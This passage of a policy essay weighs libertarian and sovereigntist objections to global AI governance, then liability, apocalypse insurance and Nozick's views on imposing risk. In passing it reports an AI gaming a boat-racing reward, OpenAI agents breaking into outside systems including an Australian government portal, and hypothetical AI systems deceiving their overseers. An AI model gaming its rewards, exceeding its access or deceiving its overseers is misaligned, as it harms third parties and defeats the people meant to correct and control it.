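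The columnist Ross Douthat made a more damaging point when he suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's technology. This objection does not depend on Thiel's motives. A government that wanted to watch everyone would need software that combines records from many sources, which companies like Palantir make.

Thiel's profits are a reason to check his argument, but they do not show that it is wrong. The same is true of the interests of officials who would gain power from a new emergency, and of AI companies whose warnings might lead to rules that burden smaller rivals. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. An expert with nothing to gain then warns you about it, and would do so 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. Your estimate should rise to 50 per cent. Suppose instead that the warning comes from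 an official who wants a bigger budget and would give it 90 per cent of the time in either case. Your estimate should stay at 10 per cent, because the official's bias makes the warning worthless as evidence but does not make the danger less likely.

Higgs's own cases also show that a government can grow in response to a real danger. German submarines were sinking American ships in 1917, and about a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. But the American and British governments justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Only evidence about the danger itself can distinguish these cases.

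### The claim that general AI is an illusion

The political scientist Milton Mueller argued in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025 that artificial general intelligence is an illusion that distorts policy. The term usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person, but Mueller points out that researchers do not agree on a definition. He also argues that an AI system pursues only the goals people give it and depends on people for electricity and machinery. On this view, governments should regulate particular uses of AI, such as medical devices, and stop preparing for a machine that takes over the world.

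The lack of a definition does little to reduce the danger, because a system that could design a lethal pathogen and deceive the people in charge of it would be dangerous whether or not anyone called it general. The point about goals is stronger, because much of the odd behaviour of AI systems comes from badly chosen instructions. In 2016, for example, an AI system that was supposed to win a boat-racing game scored more points by going round in circles and never finishing. The designers could fix this by changing how the game awarded points, but a mistake is easy to correct only if someone notices it before it has done serious harm.

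In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of an outside company. Sceptics can therefore no longer say, as they could in 2025, that AI systems have misbehaved mainly in games and laboratory tests, many of them designed to provoke misbehaviour. These incidents also weaken the assumption that developers will notice and correct mistakes before outsiders suffer, and they show why it is difficult to regulate AI one use at a time, since an agent given one task may do something quite different. Sceptics are still right that AI depends on people for power and machinery, and the harm so far has been limited.

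Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a related criticism in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the study of existential risk gives AI priority over dangers supported by much better evidence, such as climate change, partly because nobody can rule out speculative stories in which AI kills everyone. They want researchers to ask how much each danger adds to the overall chance of extinction, instead of looking for a single cause that could kill everyone directly. This approach could lower AI's priority, but would not remove it from the list of dangers to study.

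### Response risk

Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the risk that measures taken against a danger will do harm. Climate scientists already use the idea. For example, a country that blocked sunlight to cool the planet would face rapid warming if a war destroyed the equipment.

Cremer and Kemp's main political example is what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to strengthen their own authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act just 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Cremer and Kemp say the Act underpins much of the country's current surveillance. They also cite research on natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. That finding does not prove the powers caused the deaths, because governments may use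 more emergency powers when they are already handling a disaster badly.

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison with AI because they created a danger to civilisation. The United States responded by letting the president order a nuclear attack alone and by building a vast system of official secrecy. Cremer and Kemp think this made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. They fear that Bostrom's writing about worldwide surveillance could similarly help would-be autocrats. They go too far in calling surveillance his "preferred solution", since he has reservations about it, but an autocrat quoting him would probably omit them.

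Libertarians can use the idea of response risk, but Cremer and Kemp draw different conclusions from it. They want citizens to decide democratically which risks to take, and they think governments should consider banning some dangerous technologies. They point to a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have discouraged further research. Thiel would see a ban on AI research as a step towards tyranny, whereas Cremer and Kemp suggest that it might avoid the need for mass surveillance. A ban has response risks too, including the loss of useful technology and the policing needed to enforce it. Doing nothing is also a response, so its risks should be compared with those of a ban.

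### What alarm about AI has produced since 2023

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. If such warnings readily lead to world government, there should be some sign of it by now.

There is very little global governance of AI. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm but gave no international body power over AI. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature. It leaves enforcement to the member states and does not require them to apply it to national security. The new UN dialogue on AI is voluntary, and the United States has rejected global governance of AI.

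The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to being an exception. It gives the European Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, including American companies that offer them in Europe. This is real authority above national governments, but the EU already had similar powers over competition and personal data, and the act covers many ordinary risks as well as catastrophic ones.

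Events in the United States partly support Higgs. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Congress had passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, so a power from one emergency was still available for another more than seventy years later. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while alarm about AI persisted, and a ratchet effect should have made the order harder to reverse.

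Three years is too short to refute Thiel, but fear of nuclear war has lasted eight decades without producing a world government. Thiel and Wolfe themselves write that the Cold War pushed the idea of "one world" out of sight. The fear did lead to an international inspectorate, but it did much more to enlarge national armies and intelligence services. An actual disaster might have a greater effect than warnings, since governments founded the League of Nations after one world war and the United Nations after the next.

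## The case for national sovereignty over AI

Sovereigntists deny that a global body has the right to make rules for AI. Proof that AI could destroy civilisation would therefore not answer their objection, though it would answer someone who doubts the danger. In 2026 the United States government became the most powerful advocate of the sovereigntist view, although American officials also made arguments that rest on factual claims.

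### The argument from consent

The argument starts from the old idea that law is legitimate only if the people who must obey it have consented to it. In a democracy, consent means roughly that people can choose and remove their lawmakers, rather than that they agree to each law separately. If Congress passes a foolish law on AI, American voters can replace the whole House of Representatives within two years, and a new Congress can repeal the law.

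They would have no such remedy against an international regulator. Many governments would appoint it, and voters in any one country could replace only their own government, which might be one of nearly two hundred. The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted in 1999 that international organisations could be democratic, because citizens already find it hard to control their own government's foreign policy.

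Nations also differ in the risks they accept. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. A country with few doctors might welcome an imperfect AI diagnostic system that a richer country would refuse. Unlike Hayek's objection to central planning, this objection to global rules would apply even if the planners knew everything, because facts alone do not settle how much risk is worth taking.

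Sovereigntists conclude that each country should govern AI for itself. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took this position at the UN Security Council in September 2026. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," MeriTalk quoted him as saying, and he told the other governments to do the same for their own people.

Many national governments, including China's, do not hold free elections, so their citizens consent to national AI rules no more than they would to a global regulator's. A sovereigntist can reply that a global body appointed partly by such governments would be worse, since it would extend their influence to people who now elect their own governments.

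Sovereigntists have a harder time explaining why the world's people should not elect the regulator, since a world parliament would solve the problem of accountability. They therefore also need to claim that people will accept being outvoted only by those they regard as their own. Few Americans, for example, would feel bound by a majority that lived elsewhere.

### How American officials made the case

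Kratsios had set out the American position more fully in New Delhi in February. According to the official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), AI governance should serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He described international efforts as either purely symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also warned, as a libertarian might, that an obsession with safety becomes an excuse for centralisation, which makes tyrannical control more likely.

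Most of the speech was about a different kind of sovereignty, owning and using AI. Kratsios called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic and urged countries to adopt the best available technology while their own companies caught up. He offered American loans and Peace Corps volunteers to help them buy it. The United States has a commercial interest in this advice, since by his figures more than three-quarters of the billion people using American AI platforms live abroad.

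In June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, named this idea "innovation sovereignty". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he contrasted it with "digital sovereignty", in which a country tries to control every layer of its own technology. He thought the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs was a better measure of sovereignty. By that measure, a country could be fully sovereign without any say over the rules its people live under, so the term does little to support the argument from consent.

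Helberg was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies for the AI industry. At the same event, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau attacked the "myth" of global AI governance developing in the United Nations. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, 35 economies signed a joint statement at the summit, but signing it did not mean opposing global governance. The Japanese foreign ministry's copy of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* never mentions global governance, and it supports regulation that encourages innovation. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists the European Union, which has a binding AI law, among the group's members.

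Helberg has also promised to resist the "extraterritorial reach" of burdensome regulations, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. If he meant European rules for American products sold in Europe, the argument from consent supports Europe, because Europeans elected the parliament that helped make those rules. Governing AI country by country also surely includes governing what foreigners sell in each country.

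President Trump relied less on consent when he addressed the General Assembly on 22 September. He rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and mocked the danger. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* quoted him comparing people who fear AI with people who had predicted that global warming would soon kill everyone. He added that whoever wins the AI race wins. A sceptic could make the first point and a nationalist the second, but neither would hold if there were good evidence that AI might kill the winner too.

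Kratsios raised the issue of consent again at the Security Council the next day, and added that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", Anews reported. Trump had also renamed AI "super intelligence" in his Assembly speech, so American officials now use that term for AI of any kind.

### Strong government at home

Kratsios promised the Security Council "permissionless innovation", the policy Thierer recommends, but the American government has at times been far from permissive at home.

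Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, described one such case in Persuasion in June 2026. Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos in April because it was so good at cyberattacks. When the company publicly released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, which Miotti says forced Anthropic to disable both. His account needs some caution because he wants governments to ban superintelligence and mentions the episode only in passing, without giving the legal details or saying how long the restriction lasted.

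If he is right, a government that rejects global control of AI took a product away from customers around the world. Americans lost it too, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably tell them from foreigners. A libertarian would object that officials interfered with a company's property and sorted its customers by nationality. A sovereigntist can defend the action, because Congress wrote the export control law and American voters can elect a Congress that changes it.

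Some American conservatives want much stricter rules. Miotti notes that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and a fierce critic of global institutions, joined a call in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence. The statement did not specify who should enforce the ban, so Bannon could sign it without accepting a world regulator. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, co-sponsored a bill that year to bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Libertarians would see both proposals as a great expansion of state power, while sovereigntists believe a self-governing people is entitled to adopt such measures.

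In practice, "local" governance has also meant national governance. The White House has proposed a framework that would override American states' AI laws, according to an unreviewed machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Congress had not enacted the framework when AGORA collected its copy in July. A year earlier, according to Common Dreams, the Senate had rejected a Republican attempt to ban state AI laws for ten years. The vote was 99 to 1, so nearly every Republican senator opposed the ban.

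Californians could use Kratsios's words against the framework, since their representatives in Sacramento also legislate on their behalf. Federal officials can answer that Californians vote for Congress and belong to the American people. But the argument from voting would also justify an elected world parliament, so the case for stopping at the national level depends on shared nationality. That is an appeal to loyalty, which libertarians such as Somin do not accept as a reason to obey anyone.

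American practice also falls short of the accountability that Kratsios described. In August, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the government was not publishing its rules for the most advanced models, so voters cannot judge them. Voters can still punish the government for the secrecy, as they might have done in the midterm elections of November 2026, but they do not elect an international regulator.

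### Risks that cross borders

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argues that national measures are not enough because AI systems and their risks cross borders, as Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reported. This reply is damaging because it uses the sovereigntists' own principle that consent makes a law legitimate. By that principle, it should matter that Australians never elected the American legislators who decide what American companies may build, since Australians bore the consequences when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal.

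The same problem undermines the claim that each nation should choose its own level of risk. National choice works well when the risk stays mostly within a country's borders, as it does with self-driving cars. But suppose one country accepts a 1 per cent chance of global catastrophe each year for the sake of the benefits, while another accepts only 0.01 per cent. Without common rules, the first country's choice leaves people in the second with a total yearly risk of about 1.01 per cent, roughly a hundred times what they chose.

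A sovereigntist can answer that a global regulator would also set one level of risk for everyone, overriding the bold country's choice instead of the cautious one's. This is true, so no arrangement can respect every nation's preference about a shared risk. But the possible losses are unequal. The cautious country could lose its population, whereas the bold one would lose some benefits of the technology, and might only have to wait for them.

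Countries can also protect themselves without a regulator, for example by improving their defences or threatening to retaliate. These methods may be adequate against the theft of a database, but they would be useless once an uncontrollable system or an engineered pathogen was killing people everywhere, because retaliation would not help and nobody would be left to carry it out.

### Whether a treaty gives up sovereignty

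Defenders of international rules also argue that a country keeps its sovereignty when it joins a treaty, just as a person stays free after signing an employment contract. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the World Court, held that the right to make international agreements is an attribute of sovereignty. Under the U.S. Constitution, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, so the American people's representatives would have consented to it. Most arms treaties also allow a country to leave.

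This is a good answer to people who object to all treaties. It is a weaker answer to those who object to a treaty that creates a body with power to make new rules, since voters who approved the original text may be bound by decisions they never expected. Kratsios's warning about drift concerns this risk. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, has denied that this is happening. He said in NBC News' 2025 report *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* that the UN was offering platforms for cooperation and that regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions".

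The argument from consent is strongest on behalf of countries that refuse to sign. Miotti's proposal has no global regulator. Each member would ban superintelligence under its own law, and members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone else from building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would go as far as letting members disrupt an outsider's work. Outsiders forced to follow the members' rules have not consented to them, even if national governments do the forcing instead of a global regulator. Members could justify this coercion as self-defence against a danger the outsider imposes on them, but they would then be relying on the externality rather than consent.

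### Countries with no developer of their own

Most countries have no company near the frontier of AI. Their parliaments can ban a product at home, but they cannot influence what a developer trains in California or Hangzhou. At the summit in New Delhi, Guterres said the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" or by a few billionaires, according to The Telegraph India. Shortly before the General Assembly met in September, the leaders of more than 20 countries, but not the United States or China, signed a call for binding safety measures.

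Kratsios offers such countries outright ownership of American-built infrastructure. "They build it; it's yours," he said in New Delhi. He also took credit for repealing an earlier American rule that had rationed AI exports and put India in a second tier. The export controls Miotti describes came only a few months later and show how conditional such access can be. A country with its own data centre and a downloaded open model would be much less exposed to such controls, but many of the most capable models run only on computers the developer controls. Even a country with secure access would have no say over how dangerous the next system may be.

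A few smaller countries have influence. Miotti points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of those chips. Other small countries would depend on an international body for a say in decisions, and not every proposed body would give them that. The draft treaty on superintelligence would initially give vetoes only to the United States and China, so a Kenyan voter might find it no more accountable than Congress.

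### What China and the UN Secretary-General want

China supports the international bodies that the United States rejects. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council that the UN should play a central role in AI governance. China has also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Landau mentioned both this organisation and the UN when he dismissed global governance. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said no single country should dominate AI.

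China's support for the UN does not show that it would accept an authority above itself. It has a veto in the Security Council, the General Assembly cannot make binding law on AI, and China did not join the September call for binding measures. Supporting the UN requires little of it and puts pressure on the United States, whose chip controls are an obvious target of Ma's complaint about "unilateralism and protectionism". China wants a larger role for an organisation that could not compel it to do anything, so the two governments disagree less than their speeches suggest about whether a state must consent before it is bound.

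Guterres wants more than either power does, but in September he also asked for much less than a world regulator. In his last address to the Assembly as Secretary-General, he asked the governments with the greatest AI capabilities to set up channels for dialogue, and compared this with Soviet-American contacts during the Cold War. He also warned of "an extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals. That should worry sovereigntists too, since voters cannot remove a chief executive.

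### What the United States has agreed to

Despite the speeches, the United States has accepted some common commitments. In February it signed the Delhi Declaration on AI along with 91 countries and international organisations, including China, as Brookings noted in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. It had refused to sign the statement from the previous year's summit in Paris.

At home, the administration chose promises over legislation. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe its four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An outside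 auditor examines both, and an independent committee of the board reads the audits and has problems fixed.

The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but a company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. The accord also fits badly with Kratsios's account of American self-government, because Americans' representatives in Congress did not write it. Existing law still applies, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation of several AI companies.

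By early December the accord had produced mainly deadlines. After officials and the companies met on 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that each company was to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aimed to hold their first board reviews by then.

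The agreement with China resulted from Xi's visit to Washington in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments would create a channel for handling AI incidents. They also agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

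Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the alert channel was working yet.

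Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency said more vaguely that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden made a narrower commitment about the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing.

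None of this contradicts the sovereigntist position, since neither country has accepted a body with authority over it and either can leave the talks at any time. But Bessent justified the dialogue by the need to guard against shared risks, and a government that believed national law was sufficient would have little reason to ask a rival how it tests its models. Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" during the same visit to China. The countries whose leaders had asked for binding rules in September were not included in the talks.

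## Whether libertarian principles permit imposing a risk of extinction

People in countries with no AI developers would still die in a catastrophe that a foreign company caused. A libertarian can object to this without caring about national sovereignty, because the company would be risking lives that do not belong to it. Some libertarians conclude that their principles forbid building AI that might kill everyone. Others reply that a mere chance of harm violates nobody's rights, and that a state allowed to forbid risks could forbid almost anything.

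### Nozick on risk

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed whether people may impose risks on others in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known academic defence of a minimal state. He describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. Theft and assault clearly cross it, but acts that only might cross it, such as driving past a pedestrian, are harder to judge.

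Rights cannot forbid every act that risks harming someone, because almost everything people do puts somebody in slight danger. They might forbid only acts whose expected harm (its probability multiplied by its size) exceeds some limit. But libertarians in the natural-rights tradition hold that stealing even a penny violates a right, so the limit could hardly be higher than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, an act would then violate your rights whenever it had more than a one-in-a-billion chance of killing you, and ordinary driving might exceed that risk. Nozick concluded that nobody in the tradition had found a principled way to set the limit, and he did not claim to have found one himself.

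Rights also cannot allow people to impose any risk they like as long as they compensate the victims afterwards. Some injuries are beyond compensation, and the person who took the risk may not have the money. Compensating people only for injuries also leaves out fear. If a stranger says he might break your arm next month and pay you $2,000, you will spend the month afraid, even if you would think a neighbour lucky to have received the same amount for a broken arm. If the stranger decides against it, you will get nothing for your fear.

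This leaves three ways to treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the risk-taker compensates those he actually harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk. Nozick thought the third was the fairest but enormously cumbersome. For risks of death, he suggested that people could sell, during their lifetimes, the right to any compensation their estates would receive if they were killed. Extinction would leave no estate, buyer or debtor, so the risk-taker would have to compensate people beforehand.

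He also considered an argument by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to impose "normal" risks of death on one another, since each gains the same freedom in return. That may justify driving, but it does not justify a handful of companies imposing a risk of extinction on billions of people, because those people have no comparable risk to impose in return.

Nozick thinks people who forbid a risky act sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. Neighbours who forbid an epileptic to drive deprive him of something nearly everyone else does, and they may owe him the cost of taxis. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. They also owe nothing to a manufacturer who has to give up an efficient but dangerous process, because he can still earn a living in safer ways, like everybody else. An AI company forbidden to train one kind of system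 but free to sell others resembles the manufacturer. A ban that took ordinary AI tools away from particular users would be closer to the epileptic's case.

### Rothbard's objection

The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state at all, thought Nozick had conceded far too much. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes Rothbard's warning that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". Warren, a philosopher at Stanford, largely agrees. He wants to decide when force is permitted by asking whether someone has begun an aggressive act, in the ordinary sense, rather than how probable harm is. A robber who breaks into a house has begun an aggressive act, so the owner may fight back even though the robber's gun might not be loaded. Known robbers who meet for pizza make a robbery more likely, but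 nobody may attack them for that.

By this standard AI engineers are not aggressors, since they hope and usually expect that their systems will be safe. But Warren accepts an exception for imminent catastrophe, and thinks it would be permissible to kill a mad scientist to save the world. He also admits in a footnote that his idea of aggression would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. This is a serious gap in the case of AI, because training a system that a laboratory may not be able to control is much more like a dangerous experiment than a burglary. A drunk driver means no harm and will probably get home safely, yet most people think the police may stop him before he hits anyone.

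Rothbard is right that a rule against risk has no obvious stopping point, but some cases are still clear. If one counts the people at risk, imposing a known 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is much further from ordinary driving than Russian roulette is.

### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares a company that profits by endangering people, without the means to cover the damage, to a thief. Under what he calls "apocalypse insurance", AI developers would have to pay for the expected harm they impose. Ordinary insurance would not work, because insurers could sell cover against extinction cheaply, knowing that nobody would be left to make a claim. The scheme is therefore more like a fee, which developers would pay in advance to each person they put at risk.

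The fees in the table depend on three assumptions: there are 8 billion people, each life is worth $10 million (somewhat less than American regulators assume), and the developer's work has the stated chance of killing everyone in a given year.

| Assumed yearly risk of extinction | Yearly fee | Payment to each person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $800 trillion | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $1,000 |
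| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $10 |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | 10 cents |

The world produces a little over $110 trillion a year, so the fee for a 1 per cent risk would be about seven times annual world output. Nobody could pay that, so the fee would amount to a ban. The fee for a one-in-a-million risk would be less than the most profitable technology companies earn in a year. Even if each life were valued at only $1 million, the fee for a 1 per cent risk would be $80 trillion, which is still more than anyone could pay. None of these figures counts people who would otherwise have been born later.

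If anything, the table understates the compensation people would demand for large risks. Economists estimate the value of a life largely from what people accept for small risks, such as the extra wages in dangerous jobs. Someone who would take $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death might well refuse $100,000 for a 1 per cent chance, particularly if their children would die too.

A developer also cannot exempt the people who refuse from the risk. If everyone's consent were necessary, one refusal would stop the project, but if paying a fee is enough, the developer can proceed no matter how many people refuse. Some libertarians would find a fee requirement too lenient. Warren quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who objected to similar reasoning in Nozick. Barnett argued that a purchase price makes an exchange permissible because the seller agrees to it, but that compensation does not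 make aggression permissible.

Developers might object that the fee ignores the good that AI could do. Soares would let them borrow against the value they expect to create, though he sees difficulties with this. For example, a company that expected to create almost unlimited wealth could promise humanity a slightly larger share of it and then carry on as before. Expected benefits are also a weak excuse by libertarian standards, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient however good the odds are.

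Soares would prefer people to enforce the fee by refusing to trade with developers who did not pay. He does not expect the world to manage this and, as a last resort, supports a halt enforced by states.

### Why ordinary liability fails

Libertarians usually prefer lawsuits to regulators. If people can sue a company for the harm it does, the company has a reason to be careful and no official has to approve its plans. American law generally makes victims prove negligence, as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out. But someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger is strictly liable, which means he must pay for any injuries even if he took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for strengthening this system of lawsuits by treating the development of the most advanced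 AI in the same way.

Strict liability works only until the company runs out of money. If a company has assets of $100 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $1 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the system might kill a million people or many more. The expected payment for extinction is zero, since nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. Weil says in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation.

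Limited liability makes this worse, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Nozick would let a corporation limit what it owes customers, creditors and workers, who can agree to the limit by contract. It would have unlimited liability to everyone else, and he expected it to insure against this. His rule would make investors in AI much more cautious, but all the world's investors together could not cover the damages from human extinction.

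### Proposed repairs

One repair is to make insurance compulsory. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer with money at stake has reason to inspect its customers and charge reckless ones more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) assumes that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of a $20 billion liability. At $10 million a life, that sum would pay for 2,000 deaths. The paper acknowledges that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, but argues that precautions against smaller disasters should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. The correlation may be weak, because filters that stop a customer from asking for a pathogen, for example, would do little about an AI system that was hiding its intentions.

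*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows the precedent of nuclear power in proposing that only AI developers should be strictly liable for certain disasters, up to a fixed limit. The limit makes the risk insurable, and the paper argues that it changes less than it seems to, because a company can't pay more than it has anyway. The limit would still conflict with Nozick's rule, since the victims never agreed to it.

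Weil's main proposal is punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system caused harm that the developer could pay for, and the same kind of failure might have caused a catastrophe, the court would add a penalty for risking that catastrophe. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the amount developers expect to pay should roughly equal the harm they expect to cause.

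Punitive damages could discourage developers from taking very small risks of extinction, but they would do much less about the larger risks that worry people most. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit, the penalty has to be ten times the fee in the table for the expected payment to equal the expected harm. For a one-in-100-million risk of extinction, that is $8 billion, which a large company and its insurers could pay. For a one-in-a-million risk, it is $800 billion, which would probably bankrupt the company, and the original problem returns.

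The proposal also depends on near misses. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability would have trouble with dangers that give no warning. He grants in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without doing much to prevent a catastrophic one. His answer is to set the penalty for an accident according to how much the precautions against it would also help prevent a catastrophe. To judge this, a court would need a good theory of how AI fails.

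*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that such penalties would send developers a clear enough signal, and warns that they might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. It proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they create. Libertarians would dislike making taxpayers liable for harm caused by private companies, and the paper admits in a footnote that governments could not pay after an existential catastrophe either.

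Two recent laws go part of the way in this direction. California's 2025 act on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but it neither requires developers to buy insurance nor introduces punitive damages for near misses. A European Union directive, which member states were due to apply from December 2026, makes manufacturers of software, including AI, strictly liable for injuries from defective products. This adopts part of Weil's programme, but victims must still show that the product was defective, and the directive compensates only for harm that has happened.

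### Who would set the price

Insurers can price fire cover because they have records of thousands of fires. There are no records of human extinctions, and informed estimates of the risk from AI differ by several orders of magnitude. If one expert puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, the fee is either $800 trillion or $800 billion. An official who chose the first estimate would in effect ban the technology. Apocalypse insurance therefore gives whoever chooses the probability the same regulatory power that libertarians fear.

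The usual libertarian answer would be to let insurers compete to price the risk. This works well for most risks, because an insurer that charges too little loses money when claims arrive. But an insurer that underestimated the risk of extinction would never have to pay a claim, so the most optimistic insurer would charge the least and win all the business. Betting markets have a similar problem, since nobody can collect on a bet that humanity has died out. A pessimist could take money now and promise to repay more if the world survives, but the price would depend partly on interest rates and on whether anyone trusted him to repay.

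When nobody knows the probability of harm, the answer depends on who bears the burden of proof. Nozick lets a protection agency stop people from using their own methods of punishing wrongdoers on its clients unless there is good evidence that the methods are reliable. Warren objects that this permits coercion when the risk is merely unknown. Applied to AI, Nozick's rule would require developers to show that a system was safe, while Warren's approach would require their critics to show that a catastrophe was imminent. If the system could conceal its abilities, that evidence might come too late. A libertarian who thinks extinction is a serious possibility has good reason to make an exception and put the burden on developers, but should say how strong the evidence of danger must be before the burden shifts, since otherwise the exception might cover any new technology.

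### Developers in other countries

Nozick's theory makes it hard to justify a world authority that collects the fee. He gives governments no rights that individuals lack, and he thinks only the victims of a wrong, or people they have authorised, may demand compensation. If the same applies to a fee for risk, Australia's government could bill a Californian developer on behalf of Australians who wanted it to, but a global body could not collect for people who had never authorised it. At the one-in-a-million rate, Australia's 27 million people would be due about $270 million a year. An Australian court could seize the developer's property in Australia. If the developer had no property there, Australians would need the help of American courts.

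The Trail smelter case is a precedent for holding a country liable for pollution that crosses its border. In the early twentieth century, fumes from the smelter, in British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State. An international tribunal ordered Canada to pay damages, and in 1941 it also limited the smelter's future emissions. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the farmers could show ruined crops, whereas people who feared an AI system still in development could show a court only an estimate of the risk.

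If the developer will not pay or stop, the next question is whether people may use force against it. Nozick compares a country that is growing stronger, and might well attack its neighbour one day, with a country that is spinning a roulette wheel with a 2.5 per cent chance of inflicting the damage of a war. He thinks a neighbour may use force against the second country but not the first, even if the probability of harm is the same, because the first would have to make another wrong decision before it did any harm, while the second has already done everything needed for the harm to occur.

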